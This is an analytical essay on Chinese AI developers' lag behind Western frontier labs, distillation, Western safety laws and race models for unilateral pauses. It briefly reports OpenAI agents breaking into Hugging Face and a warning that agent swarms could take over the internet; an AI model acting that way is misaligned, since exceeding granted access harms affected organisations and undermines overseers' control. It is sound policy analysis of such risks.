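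Moonshot's best-known contribution is its work on the optimiser, the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of text. In February 2025 it reported that an optimiser called Muon reached the same quality as the usual one with about 52% of the computing power. If the leaders had nothing equivalent, that saving alone would cut the lag by a little over three months, at the growth rate of effective compute assumed earlier. But the leaders could use Muon too, because Keller Jordan, an American researcher, had published it in 2024, and Moonshot published its method for using it on large models.

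Z.ai claimed a larger gain for GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters, but according to Z.ai, a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion, roughly three or four times as many. Even if this is true, training it didn't necessarily take a third or a quarter as much computing power, because that depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training text.

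Efficiency may help developers sell their models more than it helps them reach the frontier. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures the use of AI at work, told Osmonbekov that GLM-5.2 and two earlier Kimi models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. A developer can do good business at that level without having the most capable model.

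### Dependent and independent progress

Epoch AI doubts that all three routes together can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, although distillation can save much more computing power when a follower wants only one narrow skill. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a surprise, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. The leaders may also pull further ahead by using their own best models to speed up research.

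Distillation and copying mainly help a follower catch up, so only its own innovations could take it past the leader. A follower's progress is dependent if it would stop once the leaders stopped advancing, and independent otherwise.

| Source of a follower's progress | Dependent on the leaders? |
|---|---|
| Answers from a stronger model | Yes, and the follower must also have access to the model |
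| A stronger model as judge | Mostly, although marking an answer is often easier than writing one, so a judge of equal ability can still help |
| Methods copied from the leaders | Yes, but followers may need months or years to use up what the leaders have already revealed |
| Methods the follower or another Chinese developer invents | No |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check | No |
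| Distilling its own larger model into a smaller one | No |
| More chips | No |

Measurements of the lag can't show how much of a follower's progress is dependent. Suppose the leader gains *r* points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The follower gains *a* points a year independently, plus *b* points a year for every point by which it trails, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. The gap *D* stays the same when both gain equally, so that *r* = *a* + *bD*, or

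*D* = (*r* − *a*) / *b*

With *r* at 14 points a year, a steady six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. A follower could have this gap while making either a quarter of its progress independently (*a* = 3.5, *b* = 1.5) or three quarters (*a* = 10.5, *b* = 0.5). These two followers would progress very differently if the leaders stopped.

The two followers would also fare differently if they could no longer copy anything while the leaders kept improving. Each follower's gap would then grow by *r* − *a* points a year, which is 10.5 points for the first and 3.5 for the second. Safeguards against distillation stop only part of the copying, and Z.ai faces new chip rules at the same time. Even so, how quickly Z.ai falls behind in 2027, if it does, will be better evidence of its dependence on American models than its current lag is.

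## Which Chinese developers Western rules reach

Unlike chip controls, laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require some AI developers to assess their models' risks and report serious accidents. There is good evidence that five Chinese developers are near the frontier, and the three American state laws probably cover none of them. The EU's AI Act probably covers at least two of the five, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the EU can enforce it only through its own market.

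### The tests in the American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies or people that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner.

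Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also send the state a summary every three months of any risk assessments of models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

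The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two thresholds and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois copied the thresholds in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show the auditor unredacted documents.

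Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because the developers of the most advanced models will offer those models in these states and everywhere else in the country. That standard applies to a Chinese company only if the company meets the tests for coverage.

| Measure | Compute test | Revenue test | Link to the territory | Largest penalty |
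|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500m for the main duties | None stated | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Stated only for the duty to file a disclosure | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
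| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None | Provider supplies the EU market | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; recall of the model |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None | None | None |

### Revenue: start-ups and conglomerates

The revenue test separates the Chinese start-ups from the conglomerates. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, and CAISI notes that the company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, Z.ai will first earn more than $500 million in 2028 and become a large developer in January 2029.

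Moonshot is closer to the revenue threshold. NDTV reports revenue of about $300 million for June 2026, but that is an annual rate, and the laws use actual revenue over a calendar year. The rate had grown by half in two months. Even if it grew that fast all year, Moonshot would take in only about $420 million in 2026. It would then pass the threshold in 2027 and become a large developer in January 2028.

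Group revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Meituan are all far above it, whatever their models earn. DeepSeek's status is less clear because it grew out of a hedge fund. If the same people still control both, the fund's income counts towards DeepSeek's total.

### Compute: probably below the American line

The table uses the rule of thumb applied earlier to LongCat 2.0 to estimate whether Chinese models pass 10²⁶ operations. The estimates assume that every developer trained on 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did, and that 5.4% of every model's parameters are active, as in GLM-5.2.

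| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations for 35 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 417 trillion |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 86 billion (assumed) | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 194 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 129 billion (assumed) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 129 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 151 billion (assumed) | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 111 trillion |
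| ByteDance's reported next model | 5 trillion | 269 billion (assumed) | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 62 trillion |

These figures are rough, and the real ones could easily be twice or half as high. Later training would add to them, but Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the American threshold only if reinforcement learning used more than twice as much computing power as the first stage of training. Alibaba therefore probably meets the revenue threshold but not the compute threshold, and Moonshot probably meets neither. ByteDance may well become the first Chinese company to meet both if it builds the model it was reportedly discussing in August.

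Moonshot's training runs will not stay below 10²⁶ operations for long. If they grew fourfold a year, as the leading developers' runs did over the long run, one would pass that level about ten months after K3.1 Pro.

California's legislators deliberately left out smaller companies behind the frontier to avoid burdening them. They acknowledged in their findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the recommendations must keep the definitions aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier, so updates could raise the threshold as the leaders advance and leave a company six months behind below it indefinitely.

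New York came closer to covering followers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version that also covered distilled models, meaning those trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. It defined large developers by whether they had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, instead of by revenue. Kimi K3 might have counted as a distilled model under that version, since American agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

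The final RAISE Act has no clause on distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the switch to a revenue test narrowed the group of large developers. Distillation also keeps down the computing total for the student, because the American company supplied the computing power that produced the teacher's answers. A law that counts only the computing power used to train the student can therefore miss a capable model.

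### When is a model in New York?

A Chinese company that passed both tests could still argue that New York's RAISE Act does not apply to it. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which seems to include publishing weights that New Yorkers can download. A copy on a New York hosting company's servers would also be operating in the state, even if Moonshot had no dealings with that company.

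However, the duties fall on the developer, not the host. One penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure on file, but the act never defines "large frontier model" and requires only large frontier developers to file. So the penalty probably doesn't apply to hosts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would be trivial for Alibaba.

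Collecting a fine could be difficult anyway. Courts generally do not enforce another country's fines, so New York's attorney general would need to find money or property within reach of an American court.

### The European Union's wider net

The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". By the estimates above, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max are well over the threshold and GLM-5.2 is close to it. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, was below it. R1's success with so little computing power prompted discussions within the European Commission about the threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The act obliges the Commission to update the threshold when technology changes.

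The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and under its guidance a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These criteria fit the Chinese developers' models better than a compute test does, because agent tasks are among their strengths.

The act covers providers outside the EU if they supply the EU market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Its preamble treats direct download as one way of putting a model on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models that pose this risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and appoint a representative in the EU if they have no base there.

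The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include requesting information and access to a model, imposing fines, and requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalls after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

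The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The flat sum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, such as Z.ai, for which it would be roughly a sixth of 2025 revenue. For a conglomerate, every $10 billion of turnover adds $300 million to the maximum. In principle, then, the EU can fine both kinds of company far more than an American state can.

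In practice the Commission depends heavily on developers' cooperation. Most of its contact with them runs through a voluntary code of practice, which signatories can follow to show that they comply with the act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but no major Chinese developer. Meta has not signed either. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the act, but the Commission has to ask them for information that signatories have already agreed to provide.

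The EU's AI Office has also taken an interest in DeepSeek. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document about closely monitoring the company because of concerns that include surveillance and military use. But Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the office's AI safety team has only 38 people. On the loosest count, twelve Chinese and seven American companies are within a year of the frontier, so the team would have two people for each company.

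The office can learn of incidents late even when companies cooperate. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code, and the EU has even less reason to expect prompt warning from a Beijing laboratory that hasn't signed it.

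### Promises made in Seoul

Voluntary commitments can include foreign developers that Western laws cannot reach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined Western developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own plan but does not require the plan to include stopping. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can penalise a company for breaking its promise.

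CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 give some idea of how cautious Z.ai was two years later. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The results show that signing did not bring Z.ai's safeguards up to the American standard. They do not show that Z.ai broke its promise, because GLM-5.2 may have been below the level of risk that Z.ai considers intolerable. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

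### A draft bill and a lawsuit

Federal law could replace the state thresholds. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

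A court order of that kind could in principle keep a Chinese model off American cloud services and app stores, but it could not stop anyone in China from training or using the model. Another proposal in Congress would have developers build in a way to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arise, but that would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

The most drastic proposal came from outside government. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI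 Development* (2026).

The suit names no Chinese company, and adding one would probably achieve little. A California judge can order OpenAI's executives to stop a training run and punish them for contempt if they refuse, but has no comparable power over Moonshot's engineers in Beijing. If the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, the makers of the world's best models would have to stop, while Moonshot, which makes the best Chinese model, would be free to continue.

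Opponents can also point to the absence of Chinese defendants. After Kimi K3 came out in July, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. That objection could influence what a judge would order and whether Congress would let the order stand, though it does not settle whether the companies broke California law.

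### What a Western government can stop

A government's power over a Chinese model depends on what the company has within the government's territory and whether the company has released the weights.

| Action by a Western government | Developer based in its territory | Chinese developer, closed model | Chinese developer, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | If the developer has an office there or wants to keep selling | Same |
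| Test the model | Yes, with the developer's help | Through the developer's service | Yes, by downloading it |
| Collect a fine | Yes | Only from money or property within reach | Same |
| Remove the model from the market | Yes | Yes, largely | The official service, but not existing copies |
| Stop the next training run | Yes | No | No |

Even a company that wants to hand over documents may be unable to, because Chinese law restricts giving data to foreign authorities.

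Because Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, it could cut off European or American customers if their governments insisted. In July it had said it planned to release the weights of an earlier model, Qwen3.8 Max.

Governments can also restrict some use of open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. Few individuals can afford that many chips, so most users rely on a hosting company. If a government ordered the hosts in its territory to drop the model, casual use there would fall sharply. The order would do much less to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group, which could rent chips elsewhere or buy its own.

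### What market access is worth

A Chinese developer will obey a Western rule if it would lose more by leaving the market than by complying. Publishing a safety plan or paying an auditor is cheap, so even modest foreign sales may justify it. Stopping a training run could make a company lose its position at home as well as abroad, and few foreign markets are valuable enough to justify that risk.

If all of Moonshot's $300 million in annual revenue came from the West, a complete ban there would cost it $300 million a year. In February it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion, which investors would pay only if they expected it to keep releasing competitive models. A pause would risk that valuation to protect a much smaller sum. But a start-up preparing to list its shares has reason to avoid a public ban, since investors pay for expected growth, much of which could be abroad. So the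 threat of a ban might persuade Moonshot to accept audits, but probably not to pause.

Releasing weights for free further weakens the threat of a ban. An American host can run Kimi K3 for American customers and earn money from it even if the government bars Moonshot itself. Moonshot would then lose sales but keep its influence and a reputation that attracts engineers.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have more to lose, because they have large businesses abroad besides AI. A Western government could threaten TikTok's advertising income, Alibaba's cloud services or Tencent's games. That gives the government leverage, but a company can respond by keeping its models out of that market and changing nothing else. For example, Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024, does not apply in the European Union. It gives Europeans no permission to use the model, but Tencent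 could go on developing successors as before.

Meituan is the least exposed to Western rules. A ban on selling LongCat 2.0 in New York or Brussels would hardly affect its main business, which is delivering meals in Chinese cities, and it trained the model on Chinese chips.

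## What happens if only the Western leaders slow down

A Western government can stop an American developer's next training run but not a Chinese developer's. If only the leaders slow down, their followers will probably still reach the capability the leaders held back from, but later than the leaders would have. How much later depends on the size of the lead and on how fast the followers can move without a leader to copy.

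### How soon the followers would arrive

Suppose the leading American developers all stop building more capable models on the same day. The followers then reach a dangerous capability after about

*T* = (*g* + *h* + *d*) / *r* months

Here *g* is the public gap, *h* is the extra lead from models the leaders have built but not released, and *d* is the distance from the leaders' stopping point to the danger. All three are in months of progress at the frontier's pace before the halt. The followers' speed after the halt, as a multiple of that pace, is *r*. The table illustrates the case where *g* is 5 and *h* is 3, both towards the upper end of what the measurements support.

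| Distance to the danger (*d*) | Followers' speed (*r*) | Followers arrive after | Time gained compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0 months | 0.5 | 16 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 1 | 20 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 40 months | 28 months |

Without a halt, the leaders would reach the danger themselves after *d* months, so the last column is *T* minus *d*. If the followers keep up the frontier's earlier pace, a halt delays the danger by eight months no matter how early the leaders stop. Stopping a year early gains extra time only if the halt also slows the followers, but it leaves a margin for error, since nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

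In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents that behaved as badly as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could be capable enough to take over the entire internet.

### Would the followers slow down or speed up?

While the leaders are advancing, *r* is close to 1. In July scaling01 found that Moonshot's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 13.8 points a year and Z.ai's by 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 18.1 for Anthropic when Mythos Preview is excluded.

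A halt would remove part of what drives the followers' progress, because the leaders would produce no better answers to train on. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped, when it has less and less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research moves at a steady pace, it catches up after

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months

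where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research on the day of the halt, and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month.

In Gan's main example, where research also speeds up over time, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from copying. It takes 12 months to catch up, so *r* is 0.5. Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and worked backwards to get the 81%. Nobody has measured either figure, so the example illustrates how a halt could halve the followers' speed but isn't evidence that it would.

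How quickly a follower advances after the leaders stop depends heavily on how much of its progress comes from its own research rather than copying. The two invented followers compared earlier are both six months behind. By Gan's formula, the one that makes a quarter of its progress independently would reach the leaders' stopping point in 11 months, and the one that makes three quarters would reach it in seven. After that, they would have nothing left to copy. If their own research continued at a steady pace, another 12 months' worth of frontier progress would take the first follower four years and the second 16 months. The 40 months in the table could therefore be much too short for a follower that relies heavily on copying.

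Other effects of a halt would speed up the followers. The leaders would need far fewer chips, so their suppliers would look for other buyers and press Washington to let them sell to China. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so *r* is about 1.4.

Researchers might also move. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but some would have less reason to stay at a company that had stopped building better models. Beijing could spend more if it saw a chance to take the lead. Epoch AI already sees signs of a stronger push towards human-level general AI in China's latest five-year plan.

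AI itself may also raise *r*. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Followers whose AI reaches the same level will get the same help from it, though they will have fewer chips to run it on.

The followers' speed seems most likely to be between 0.5 and 1 in the first year of a halt. The leaders' answers would stop improving at once, while chips, staff and money would take time to move. After that, the followers' speed would depend mostly on their access to chips.

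### Duties, delays and halts

The calculation assumes a complete stop, which few people propose. Most proposals would cost the leaders much less time.

Safety duties are the mildest form of restraint. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version is already in effect inside Anthropic.

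A single two-week delay barely affects an eight-month lead, but repeated delays add up. If a developer releases a model every three months and a rule adds two weeks each time, the developer moves 13% more slowly. Over a few years, its lead settles at a lower level instead of disappearing, because followers also have less to copy. On the assumptions used above, a lead of 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index would shrink to about 5.8 against the heavily dependent follower and to 3.3 against the more independent one.

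Duties may also save time by preventing accidents. Parrack, who argues for slowing down, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

A longer delay uses up part of the lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability. An eight-month lead can provide one extra year only if *r* falls to two thirds, and two years only if it falls to one third. That may be why Amodei's plan also includes coordination with other governments.

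The timing of a delay also matters. Gan simulated a ceiling on monthly risk and a required lag in the models that developers use for research. Both made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the world's overall risk of one, because they slowed the leader mostly near the end, when a racing follower could catch up at a high level of capability.

The nonprofits suing five American companies in November want an indefinite halt, which would use up the Western leaders' whole lead. Leaders who saw a Chinese developer about to pass them would be under great pressure to restart, so the halt could easily turn out to be temporary and end without a plan. They would probably restart in a hurry and after losing some of their staff.

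| Regime | Effect on an eight-month lead | Most likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | Costs weeks, or more if every new model adds a delay | The duties are too weak to prevent an accident |
| Delay of four months | Uses half of it if *r* is 1 | Followers are closer or faster than the leaders thought |
| Indefinite halt | Uses all of it in 8 to 16 months | Followers reach the danger first, or the leaders restart in a hurry |

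### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

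A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's. That gives it a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, which happens at

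*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader therefore chooses this level, or 1 if the result is higher. With *e* at 1, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster for a lead of 0.5 and a 75% chance for a lead of 0.25, because the leader chooses less safety when its lead is smaller.

The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas. The calculations treat each team's capability as a random number between 0 and 2, so capability can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

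| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row here. The paper found one case where extra teams can reduce the risk, which is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

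More information also raises the risk here. Teams that don't know how they compare with their rivals choose a moderate level of safety, while a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Taken literally, this means that publishing an estimate of the Chinese lag would be dangerous whenever the estimated lag is small.

### Adding a law that binds only the leader

The original model has no laws, but a law requiring only the leader to choose complete safety is easy to add. If there are two teams, *e* is 1 and all capabilities are known, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just below 1 − Δ.

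| Leader's lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster with no law | Chance of disaster if the law binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

When the lead is small, the law helps because it stops the leader from cutting corners, and the follower needs to take only a moderate risk to win. With a lead of 0.75, the law makes things worse, because a leader who would have won fairly safely loses to a follower that takes a huge risk to overtake it. A law that required only as much safety as the leader's advantage allows would avoid this, but the leader would have chosen that level without a law.

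Several of the model's assumptions fit the Chinese developers badly:

- The race has one winner, and the losers' systems never matter. In reality a follower can finish months after the leader and cause its own disaster.
- Each team's capability is fixed. Chinese developers copy the leaders, so a leader that slows down also slows them.
- Cutting precautions always saves time. OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 suggest that it sometimes costs time.
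- Every team wants the same prize. Epoch AI suggests that some developers may aim for cheap, good models and not be racing for the greatest capability at all.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. This assumption is reasonable for a worldwide loss of control but not for a smaller accident, which may ruin only the company that caused it.

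The result for a law that binds only the leader depends heavily on the first and last of the four assumptions. A Chinese company that makes money by selling a model six months behind the frontier has little reason to gamble everything on overtaking Anthropic. But a government that thought its security depended on the outcome might take that gamble.

### Later models and an experiment

In later work, teams make repeated choices about safety instead of a single one. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in every round whether to follow precautions, and the chance of a disaster rises with the number of times the winner has ignored them. *To regulate or not* (2019) considers larger groups. With more teams, it is more likely that at least one ignores safety and wins, so regulation is necessary in more situations.

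*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether a country would want to race. In the model, the stronger side usually wins, but racing improves either side's chances and brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both sides paused, and 50% if only the follower raced. If one racer is enough to create the full risk, the follower gains from racing only if losing safely is worth about half as much to it as winning, or less. A follower that expects to do fairly well in second place should therefore prefer to pause. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that Chinese developers would always exploit a Western pause, although it assumes they agree that the risk is 15%.

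Models of the AI race from 2026 focus more on what companies can observe about their rivals. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the others to give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before rivals can see what a company has built internally, as with the American leaders' unreleased AI models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Fudenberg and Koh found that such hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

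The models cover different situations, which is why these results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. When teams can't agree to stop, knowing that a rival is close encourages them to cut corners. Once they are willing to stop together, they need to know whether the others have really stopped.

The evidence from human behaviour is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

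The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was weaker and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

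If companies behave similarly, visible restraint by the leaders might encourage some restraint among followers. But companies may not behave like volunteers in a short game, because they answer to investors and a government, while the volunteers risked only their own winnings.

### Spending the lead on safety

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has a large enough advantage over China to slow down. Parrack considers the American lead of a few months less important than a ninefold advantage in computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't run every experiment at the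 same time.

On these figures, an American lab could let its lead shrink and then match a Chinese competitor's speed with less than a third of its own computing power. It could use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

In Gan's model, the leader could slow down even more. It normally spends half of its computing power on capabilities research, but could cut that share to about 0.9% without being overtaken. This is because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability, and speed grows with the square root of computing power. The leader therefore needs only 0.13², or 1.7%, of its normal research budget. If the follower's own research ran at 75% of the leader's full speed, the leader would need 56% of that budget.

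Parrack discusses several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept competing. Four Chinese developers, each with as much computing power as the one in Parrack's example, would together have more than the American laboratory. Chip controls could also fail.

Chinese developers have kept pace in recent years with roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which raises another doubt about a slowdown by Western leaders alone. Parrack would attribute much of that to copying, and warns that the American lead is largely an illusion if others can distil or steal the leaders' models. Slowing down would give American laboratories time to improve their security. There is therefore a good case for a delay of a few months, which is shorter than the existing lead. A slowdown of several years would be safe only if the laboratories first made their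 models much harder to copy.

### The fear of handing over the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. The US Treasury is blunter in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

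The best argument for this position is about safety as well as power. If careful developers halt and less careful ones build the most dangerous systems first, a catastrophe becomes more likely. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards than American models, which is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions.

However, several of 2026's most serious published incidents involved American models. A halt by the leaders lowers the risk if the months it gains make the followers' eventual systems safer than the leaders' would have been. That depends on how safe the leaders' systems are now, and Amodei's worry about a swarm on the internet suggests they are not very safe.

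*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count as leading in AI, how large the advantage must be and how long it must last. National power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and engineers. Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

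The argument also has no obvious limit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The fear of losing the lead is a strong objection to an indefinite halt but a weak one to audits or a delay of a few weeks. Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a stop.

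### Correcting the leaders first

The leaders will normally be the first to build dangerous systems because they are ahead. Amodei's plan partly reflects this. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and it wants governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The plan includes China only in the last step, although Amodei doesn't insist on the order.

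Gan's simulations appear to strongly support a pause by the leader alone. In them, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and 27% if both pause. Including the follower therefore lowers the chance by only two percentage points.

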